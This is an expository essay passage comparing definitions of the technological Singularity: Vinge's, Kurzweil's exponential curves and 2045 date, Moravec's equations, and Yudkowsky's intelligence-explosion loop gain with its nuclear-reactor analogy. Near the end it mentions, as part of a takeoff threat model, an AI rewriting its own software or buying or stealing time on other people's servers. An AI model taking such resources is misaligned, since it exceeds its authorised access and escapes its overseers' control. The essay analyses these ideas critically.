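Vinge's 2005 wording avoids Szabo's objection. The stock market was unpredictable before computers existed and is part of the ordinary uncertainty against which Vinge measured the Singularity. But he returned from this milder claim to the strong one less than two years later, when he used the flatworm comparison and remarked that the Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". The comparison implies the strong claim because a flatworm can't form even a vague idea of opera, although Vinge may have chosen the image partly because it was funny.

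The comparative version says only that the Singularity makes the future less predictable than earlier inventions did. It therefore also needs a threshold for how much predictability must be lost, and Vinge never proposed a way to measure the loss. One possible measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers every yes-or-no question with 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If good forecasters used to score well below 0.25 on long-range questions and their scores then rose towards it, the future would have become measurably less predictable. A war or a financial crisis could also raise their scores, however, so the measurement would have to come with evidence that superhuman minds were responsible.

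In his 2007 and 2010 talks, Vinge defined the singularity as the point when people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is a demanding condition, since a machine that surpassed people at everything except writing novels would not meet it. But observers could check it by comparing abilities, without deciding how unpredictable the future had become.

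## Kurzweil's definition: a date read from exponential trends (1999–2024)

Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030 as a personal judgement, whereas Kurzweil named a single year, 2045, and supported it with measurements of how much computing a dollar buys. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". This wording sets no threshold for speed or depth, so any precision in the definition comes from the curves Kurzweil used to date the period.

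Kurzweil began forecasting because of his work as an inventor. In an essay reissued in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he explained that most inventors fail because of bad timing, even when their inventions work. He therefore began to track how fast components improved, so that he could design for the technology that would exist when he finished an invention.

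### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil stated his law in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: as order grows exponentially, the time between important events gets shorter. He set out the premises more fully in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001):

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next stage, so its rate of progress grows exponentially.
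2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself also grows exponentially.
3. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, and the same law covers both.
4. Any particular method, which he called a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new paradigm then takes over.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, like those used in the 1890 American census, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional circuits would follow.

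Kurzweil had plotted the machines' computing power per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and was surprised to find that the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Every two years, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the smaller circuits ran twice as fast, which quadrupled computing power and so explained the yearly doubling.

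Kurzweil separately claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts" in progress generally doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if each decade counts at the speed it reaches at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Smooth growth gives about 14,800. This claim is much harder to check than the one about computing because nobody has a unit for a "year of progress".

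By 2005 Kurzweil was also saying that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take only 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If every period were half as long as the one before, the series 14 + 7 + 3½ + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's rule doesn't require this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive 20-year portions take roughly 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years, and their sum has no finite limit. Bess's practical point still applies, because the rule eventually leads to 20 years' worth of progress in a few weeks, and such a world would be hard to imagine.

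### Kurzweil's equations

In a mathematical supplement to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil tried to derive the curve from its causes. He let V stand for the power of computing per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. This is the p = 1 case of the general growth equation, in which positive feedback produces a constant doubling time.

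To explain why the doubling time had shortened, he added the money that people spend on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

Kurzweil's solution in the 2001 essay contains a slip. He gave V = a·(b^(ct))^(dt), with a, b, c and d as constants, and called it a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. But the two exponents multiply to give b^(cdt²), and the growth rate of that curve rises only by a fixed amount each year. He gave the correct solution in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005):

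W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

The corrected curve is a true double exponential, but all of its acceleration comes from N. Kurzweil assumed the growth in spending rather than deriving it. If spending levelled off, N would be constant and the equation would return to ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers would have to level off eventually, because it can't grow faster than the economy forever.

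He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Working out some values shows how gentle the second level of growth is:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
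| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The growth rate does grow exponentially, but it takes 57 years to double.

### Moravec's equations and infinity at a finite date

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate of the brain's power Vinge had used, started from nearly the same story and arrived at infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each new piece of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. In the past, people worked without help from computers and added to knowledge at a steady rate, so W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

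Moravec next supposed that computers do all the work, so that knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to their speed (V). Solving dW/dt = V gives V = −1/t, where time runs from negative values up to zero. Computing power rises slowly for a long time, resembles an exponential around t = −1 and becomes infinite at t = 0. He thought the most realistic case was a mixture in which people work steadily and computers gradually overtake them. This gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which grows exponentially at first and still becomes infinite at t = 0.

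The two men therefore disagreed about how ideas combine. With the constants set to 1, their cases look like this:

| Who adds to knowledge, and how it affects computing power | Equations | Growth of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| People only; each idea multiplies power | dW/dt = 1, V = e^W | exponential |
| Computers only; each idea adds to power | dW/dt = V, V = W | exponential |
| Computers with exponentially growing budgets; each idea adds to power | dW/dt = e^t·V, V = W | double exponential |
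| Computers only; power rises with the square of knowledge | dW/dt = V, V = W² | infinite at a finite date |
| Computers only; each idea multiplies power | dW/dt = V, V = e^W | infinite at a finite date |

Kurzweil called his additive assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double performance, together they quadruple it. But this multiplicative assumption is Moravec's, and it leads to infinite knowledge. Kurzweil worked through that case in the 2005 appendix and rejected it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential.

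The first reason is weaker than it looks, because finite resources also rule out an endless double exponential. As with the 1960 population curve, they mean only that the growth must stop before it reaches infinity. In his *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil put the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, a limit his own curve would eventually pass.

Moravec had a better reason to doubt his own equation, V = e^W. He called it "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computing. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^(√W), but they still produced a singularity. It disappeared only when V was proportional to W. He then supposed that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total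 power grows as W². To his surprise, this modest assumption also produced a singularity.

On a mailing list in 1999, Hal Finney objected that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and ever more computers and people are hard to coordinate. Another participant replied that such exercises reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. A contributor to Hanson's collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, had made a similar point in 1998, writing that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In the equation dx/dt = x² − 0.01x³, for example, the second term hardly matters while x is small, so x seems to be heading for infinity, but growth stops at x = 100, where the two terms cancel.

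Four years later, Moravec replaced his page with *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), which shows that a small change in the equation can decide whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. As in the general growth equation, any exponent above 1 has this result. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which never reaches infinity, but squaring the logarithm makes x infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix uses the version with the unsquared logarithm, which stands for the benefit each user gets from a larger network. His forecast of finite growth therefore depends on whether that benefit rises with the logarithm or slightly faster, and data on the price of computers could not settle this.

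### How Kurzweil got 2045

Kurzweil gave two dates that people often confuse. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, by 2029. The Singularity was to follow in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation from the book, and it needs only multiplication:

1. Simulating the functions of one human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, so 10 billion brains come to 10^26.
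2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore provide 10^26, about as much as all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. A year's spending will then buy 10^35, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

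Kurzweil's dates depend only weakly on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought that a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection might need 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16. By his formula, $1,000 of computing would then match all human brains about six years later. This tolerance for error is a major advantage of forecasting with exponentials, since even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only ten doublings.

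The same property makes the choice of a billion important. AI Impacts objects that nothing in the argument explains why the break comes when new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In the early 2030s, machines would already add as much computing capacity each year as all of humanity has, which seems disruptive enough. Kurzweil said the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough by then. AI Impacts grants that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. That would make 2045 the latest date for the break, but Kurzweil presented it as the date itself.

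The steps also don't fit his curve very well. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings, or one about every five months, but his fitted formula gives a doubling time of eight to ten months in those years. In the appendix, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 around 2049. Four years is a small difference in a forecast of this kind, but it suggests that he chose 2045 as a reasonable round date in the middle of the decade and did not calculate it strictly.

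AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil counted the hardware produced in a year instead of the total in use, though the two are probably similar if computers last only a few years. Software is a bigger gap, since Kurzweil himself said that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that working models would be ready by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with the hardware curve, so his calculation doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

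Moravec's forecasts show how such dates can move. In 1988, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for human-level intelligence before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Finney noticed in 1999 that Moravec now expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2040. In about a decade, the date had become ten years later than the one for the personal computer, or thirty years later than the one for the supercomputer.

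### An exponential curve has no special point

Choosing a billion is a problem because no year on an exponential curve stands out from the others. If something doubles every year, the next decade's growth repeats the last decade's with every value multiplied by 1,024. A hyperbolic curve like the one in the 1960 population paper does have a special date, the year when the formula reaches infinity, but Kurzweil rejected curves of that kind. He said in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates would stay finite and that, mathematically, there would be no discontinuity.

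Kurzweil often referred to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. But the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends, and on a logarithmic scale there is no knee. On an ordinary chart, the curve seems to start rising when it reaches about 5 per cent of the chart's height, which is always 4.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. With yearly doubling, a chart that ends in 2010 has its knee in late 2005, and one that ends in 2050 has it in late 2045.

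As expected, Kurzweil kept finding the knee close to the present. In 2001 he compared the growth of computing to grains of rice that double on each square of a chessboard, and said that the world had just reached the second half of the board, where the amounts become unmanageable. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s.

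A double exponential doesn't solve the problem, because its growth rate is itself an exponential, which has no special point either. Kurzweil wrote that growth would look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century. In his fitted formula, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of 1.8 per year in 2000 and 2.7 per year in 2045. The second rate is faster but far from vertical, and a company that could plan for the first could probably plan for the second.

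A special point has to come from outside the curve, and Kurzweil did name one. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he said the Singularity would come when technical progress became so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". This is a real threshold, close to Vinge's. But the price of computing can't show when people will cross it, because that depends on how much change they can follow.

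Kurzweil also compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, but he thought people could still make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without going there.

### The redesign cycle in Kurzweil's own account

Kurzweil's account combines smooth exponential curves with self-improving machines like Good's. The first premise of his law is positive feedback. In the questions and answers, he said that nonbiological intelligence would have access to its own design and improve itself "in an increasingly rapid redesign cycle". In *The Six Epochs*, he wrote that machines would improve their own abilities in a feedback cycle too fast for unaided humans to follow. He had already imagined, in the 2001 essay, a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster,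 whose first project is to make themselves even more intelligent.

Since both definitions involve positive feedback, they differ in how Kurzweil dates the event. His calculation of 2045 doesn't use the redesign cycle. The multiplication would give 2045 if a machine began to redesign itself in 2031, and also if no machine ever did but people kept making chips cheaper on schedule. Kurzweil uses the cycle mainly to explain why growth could continue once it had become too fast for people to manage, in answer to those who thought it would have to stop there.

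### S-curves and lists of milestones

Exponential growth in nature usually ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food, so their numbers follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies technological forecasting, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that Kurzweil had mistaken S-curves for exponentials. The two are hard to tell apart early on. A standard logistic S-curve is only 1 per cent below the matching exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent. The prices of early computers scatter far more widely than that, which makes such small differences hard to detect.

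Kurzweil had already discussed the rabbits in 2001. He agreed that each paradigm, including Moore's law, follows an S-curve, but argued that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so the combined curve stays exponential. This had happened four times in computing. He also thought that technology doesn't depend on a fixed resource the way rabbits depend on food, because it draws on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity in changing markets. He saw no physical limit that would matter in this century.

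This reply explains how exponential growth could outlast vacuum tubes, but it doesn't show that the growth must outlast silicon. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new ceiling is higher than the last by a similar factor and each new paradigm arrives in time. Four successful transitions are encouraging evidence, but they all come from one industry, which Kurzweil studied because it had kept growing. A LessWrong reviewer, in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, had the impression that Kurzweil had cherry-picked his examples, and said that plenty of technologies have broken his law. Passenger aircraft, for example, became much faster until the late 1950s, but ordinary airliners still fly at about the same speed today. In *Singular Simplicity*, Alfred Nordmann (2008) rejected the step from exponential growth to a Singularity as simple and wrong.

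Kurzweil's widest-ranging evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer by how long ago each happened and how long the next took to arrive. On logarithmic scales they form a fairly straight line, from two billion years between life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To answer the obvious objection that he chose the milestones himself, Kurzweil combined 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined data formed a thicker line with the same direction. Modis had grouped the events on such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which show the same pattern.

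Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not a bias they share. Most people remember recent events in more detail, so a list might include the personal computer and the Web, but only one or two events from any given hundred million years of the distant past. The chart also has a built-in slope. The next milestone after any event on the list must have happened by now, so the gap between them can't be longer than the time since the event. An event from two billion years ago can be followed by a gap of a billion years, but one from 20 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 20. A chart drawn in 1900 with the same habits would have shown the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

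Modis drew the opposite forecast from these milestones. In his 2002 paper *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He chose the S-curve, partly because it fitted better and partly on grounds of common sense. The S-curve implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. So we can't tell from the milestones Kurzweil cited as evidence of acceleration whether it will continue.

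### The 2024 restatement and the price of computing

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. He now defined the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", expanding their minds "millions-fold". He stressed that the word is a metaphor for a change people can't yet comprehend, and that growth rates will not become infinite. In its review, Nautilus noted that he describes his definition as somewhat different from other people's, and that his expectations had hardly changed in 20 years.

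However, the predicted change had become smaller. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the machines built in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a version in which people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By 2024, the factor was in the millions. If everyone on Earth expanded their mind a millionfold, total human intelligence would be a million times its present level, a thousandth of the 2005 figure.

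By Kurzweil's own figures, the price-performance of computing has improved more slowly than he predicted in 2005, although he wrote in 2024 that progress was still on schedule. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is the doubling time he gives. In 2005 he had said that price-performance was doubling every year and would speed up. Yearly doubling would have produced a 260,000-fold improvement, more than 20 times what he reported.

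His forecasts for particular years can also be checked. A dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and buys about 48 billion now, according to David Honigmann's review of the book in the *Spectator*. This is a 4,000-fold improvement, whereas Kurzweil's factor of 11,200 would give about 134 billion. For $1,000, that is roughly 5 × 10^13 by Honigmann's figures and 1.3 × 10^14 by Kurzweil's factor. Kurzweil had forecast 10^16 by 2020 in the questions and answers, and by about 2023 in the appendix. His forecast was 75 to 210 times too high, a delay of eight to ten years at one doubling every 16 months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he also predicted that computing per dollar would grow another billionfold in 25 years. This requires a doubling every ten months, but at the reported rate the 30 doublings would take 40 years.

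Independent measurements show slower improvement. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, and found that performance per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 graphics card at $1,599 in 2022 and its successor, the RTX 5090, at $1,999 in January 2025. At ordinary 32-bit precision, both cards deliver about 52 billion operations per second per dollar. If performance per dollar had doubled every 16 months, the newer card would have delivered about three times as many. Estimates differ partly because people count different operations. Neural networks can often use less precise arithmetic, on which newer chips have improved faster.

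Half of Kurzweil's explanation for yearly doubling stopped being true around the time his book appeared. Transistors kept shrinking, but smaller ones no longer ran much faster, because the chips would have overheated. Engineers have since gained speed mainly by making many processors work in parallel. Even so, it isn't clear that the growth rate has stopped rising. Kurzweil's 2024 figures imply an average doubling time of about 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months since then. But in 2001 he stressed that the graph curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, and in 2024 he described it as "a roughly straight line".

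This slower growth pushes the date back. The 2005 calculation requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. Starting from 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023, this takes another 39 doublings, which would end around 2076 at 16 months each and in the early 2120s at two and a half years each. The target set in 2024 is smaller. If a millionfold expansion means 10^22 calculations per second for each person, $1,000 would buy it around 2058 at the 16-month rate, and $100,000 would buy it around 2049.

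## The Singularity Institute's definition: intelligence that improves intelligence (2000–2013)

The feedback-loop definition describes a process in which intelligence improves intelligence, so it sets no date, unlike Kurzweil's definition, whose date moves whenever the price of computing departs from his curve. People associate the feedback-loop definition with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. In its early years, however, the Institute defined the Singularity as the arrival of a smarter-than-human mind and expected the feedback loop to follow.

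### From chip speeds to smarter minds

Yudkowsky himself had started from a trend in computing. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the Institute's present name). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's central argument, which begins with the claim that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. If artificial intelligences do the research, speed should double every two years of their own working time, which passes twice as quickly after each doubling. The second doubling therefore takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months.

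The periods 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so this is hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky got a start date of 2021 by comparing computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. On these assumptions, computers would have become infinitely fast in 2025.

The argument assumes, as Kurzweil's calculation does, that the software would be ready when the hardware was. It also assumes that research consists only of thinking. A chip designer who thinks sixteen times faster still has to wait for someone to build the factory, and if that takes two years, the doublings can't come much faster. On his website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

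*The Plan to Singularity*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in January 2000, described the Singularity "by the old definition" as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. By then, he was defining the event without a curve of technological progress. For Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring it about, the goal was at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. These were project deadlines, so meeting them depended on what he and his colleagues could build, and cheaper chips alone would not have been enough.

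### One smarter mind would be enough

The Institute kept the old definition. In April 2004, Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted the Institute's account of the Singularity as the moment when people create smarter-than-human intelligence, by enhancing the brain, linking it directly to computers or building AI. The Institute explained the name with Vinge's comparison to the centre of a black hole. Its account placed the feedback loop after the Singularity, which "snowballs once it occurs" because the first smart minds can create smarter ones.

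*What is the Singularity?* (2010, cited here from a blogger's copy), a longer introduction on the Institute's website, discusses faster, smarter and self-improving minds. Its case for faster minds compares neurons with light and computer chips. Signals travel along the fastest human neurons at about 150 metres a second, and light is two million times as fast. Most neurons can fire at most 200 times a second, while the chips of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. The Institute concluded that a mind could in principle think a million times faster than a person, and so experience as much time as has passed since Socrates in under 22 hours. But it considered speed comparatively unimportant.

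The Institute compared humans with chimpanzees to show that the quality of a mind matters more. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with prefrontal areas six times as large, and the DNA of the two species is 98.4 per cent similar. The other 1.6 per cent of three billion base pairs is 48 million pairs. At two bits per pair, that is 12 million bytes, about as much data as a few digital photographs. So a small change in design can separate an animal that builds computers from one that doesn't. But the comparison doesn't show how hard such a change is to find, and evolution took about five million years to produce this one.

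Of the three properties, the Institute considered only smarter-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity, and it called the rise of that intelligence the key moment. One mind significantly beyond the human level would be enough, without great speed or "improvement after improvement". Under this definition, the Singularity would have happened even if engineers built a superhuman mind and nobody could find a way to build a better one, a case that Vinge's 1993 essay left open.

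The Institute's reasoning was also close to Vinge's. It argued that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, even though human brains hadn't changed in between, so people today should have even less chance of predicting a world with better brains. The Institute's first definition was therefore closely related to the unpredictability definition. It defined the Singularity as the arrival of a smarter mind and treated unpredictability and the feedback loop as two of the effects.

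### Three schools of thought

In September 2007, Yudkowsky gave the loop a place of its own among the meanings of the word. In an essay on the Institute's blog about the three major schools of Singularity thought, Yudkowsky (2007) separated a core claim from a strong claim in each:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
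| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | If technology can create minds smarter than any human, it closes a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

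He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. He was annoyed by writers who mashed the three definitions together into "Singularity paste", and he acknowledged that the original meaning was Vinge's.

The table classifies the ideas more accurately than the people who held them. Vinge sometimes made only the milder claim that the future would be harder to understand, and Kurzweil's account included a redesign cycle that belongs under Intelligence Explosion.

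Yudkowsky also held that something counts as a school only if it has premises and a conclusion. As an example that failed this condition, he cited an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. It defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He asked what makes this moment interesting apart from its definition. The loop meets his condition because it starts from a premise about where technology comes from and reaches a conclusion about what happens when technology changes that source.

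The online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing adopted this sense of the word. The Singularity entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, lists all three schools and notes that the site broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* gives the plainest definition of the loop, in which an intelligent agent "analyzes the processes that produce its intelligence", improves them and creates a successor that does the same, until the process reaches some limit. This definition doesn't require smarter-than-human intelligence, so it would also cover a machine of fairly low intelligence that kept producing more intelligent ones.

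### How the loop closes

In a five-minute talk in 2007, Yudkowsky explained the mechanism with brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a computer. His example has these steps:

1. Human intelligence produces technology, including, eventually, an interface that makes its users substantially more intelligent.
2. The users apply their improved intelligence to designing a second generation of interfaces.
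3. People with second-generation interfaces are smarter still, and do an even better job of designing the third.

Good had made the same argument about machines that design machines. Yudkowsky's version doesn't require a thinking machine, though he called an AI that rewrites its own source code the purest case. The Institute expected a human enhancement loop to run more slowly at first, and it allowed for mixed loops, such as biologically enhanced people working on an AI project.

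Technology has always helped people make more technology, so that feedback alone doesn't distinguish the Singularity Institute's loop from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky (2013) identified the difference in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Agriculture, science and computers all led to further inventions, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms, so every generation of inventors has worked with much the same brain. An AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that does the inventing.

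A better mind is not necessarily a better designer. A brain implant might give its users perfect memory without making them better at designing implants, if slow surgical trials are limiting progress. An improvement creates a feedback loop only when it strengthens an ability that limits the next improvement. This is easier to imagine for an AI that writes software, since its own design is software, but even an excellent programmer may lack the idea for a better mind.

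Yudkowsky's talk blurred the distinction between a loop that exists and a loop that takes off. He said that if people can improve intelligence "even a little", the process accelerates, like a pen that someone has tried to balance on one end. Such a pen always falls over, so the comparison assumes that the loop takes off. The Institute's website also used the image of toppling the first domino in a chain, which can illustrate either outcome. If each falling domino has a 90 per cent chance of knocking over the next, there is a chain reaction, but it stops after an average of ten dominoes.

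### The loop gain

The loop gain, k, determines which of the two outcomes occurs. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky defined k as the average number of "further improvements of similar magnitude" that each improvement triggers. The strong claim was that k exceeds 1.

If k is 0.9, the first improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, these lead to 0.81, and so on:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

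For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.99, the total is a hundred improvements, and when k is 0.999, it is a thousand. When k is exactly 1, each round brings one more improvement for as long as the chain continues. When k is above 1, each round brings more improvements than the last and the sum has no limit, so growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of energy, the physical limits of computation or a lack of further ideas.

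| Loop gain | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 | 2.5 × 10^42 |

The core claim is true in every row, because each improvement helps to produce others, but the strong claim is true only in the last two. After ten rounds, a gain of 0.99 has produced 9.6 improvements and a gain of 1.01 has produced 10.5. Someone who watched only those rounds could easily fail to notice that the first process will level off at 100 improvements, while the second won't stop by itself.

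A gain below 1 doesn't always mean a small effect. Suppose each improvement makes an AI 5 per cent better. Ten improvements make it 1.6 times as good, and a hundred make it about 130 times as good. With a gain of 0.99, a machine that started at human level could end up far above it even if the strong claim is false. But if "similar magnitude" means equal amounts instead of equal percentages, the same hundred improvements make it only six times as good. The 2007 essay doesn't specify which is meant, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence to settle the question.

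The formula also assumes that k is constant. Engineers usually make the easy improvements first, so a loop could start with a gain of 1.1 and fall below 1 as those run out, long before it came near any physical limit. The strong claim therefore requires the gain to stay above 1 all the way to superintelligence.

### The uranium pile in Chicago

The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. Good had hinted at the same comparison with his phrase "critical size". Yudkowsky used it in the 2007 essay, and *Why AI may not foom* notes that he alluded to it repeatedly in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky's 2013 report tells the story of the first reactor in enough detail to show what the loop gain leaves out.

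On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each time they moved it, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value, as it does in a chain reaction with k below 1. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would climb without levelling off. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings.

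The gain during those minutes was only 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons takes about 1,156 generations to double, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, which is very slow for neutrons. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are released at the moment of fission, but about 0.6 per cent come later, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, the gain would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so they limited how fast it could grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a gain of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast, and nobody could have moved a control rod in time to stop it.

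The same gain per cycle can thus mean a gentle rise or a disaster, depending on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky counted as prompt anything an AI could do without waiting for new chip factories, such as rewriting its own software or buying or stealing time on other people's servers. Brain-computer interfaces are at the slow extreme. If each generation took ten years to design and test, and made its users 10 per cent better at the work, designers after a century would be about 2.6 times as good as those at the start. That would still be a feedback loop in intelligence, but society would have decades to get used to it.

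In the report, Yudkowsky named three ranges of the gain. He called a gain below 1 an "intelligence fizzle" and one slightly above 1 an "intelligence combustion". He reserved "intelligence explosion" for a prompt gain much greater than 1. For comparison, k may be around 2.3 in a nuclear weapon. His model for combustion was the world economy, in which people reinvest their discoveries and output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades.

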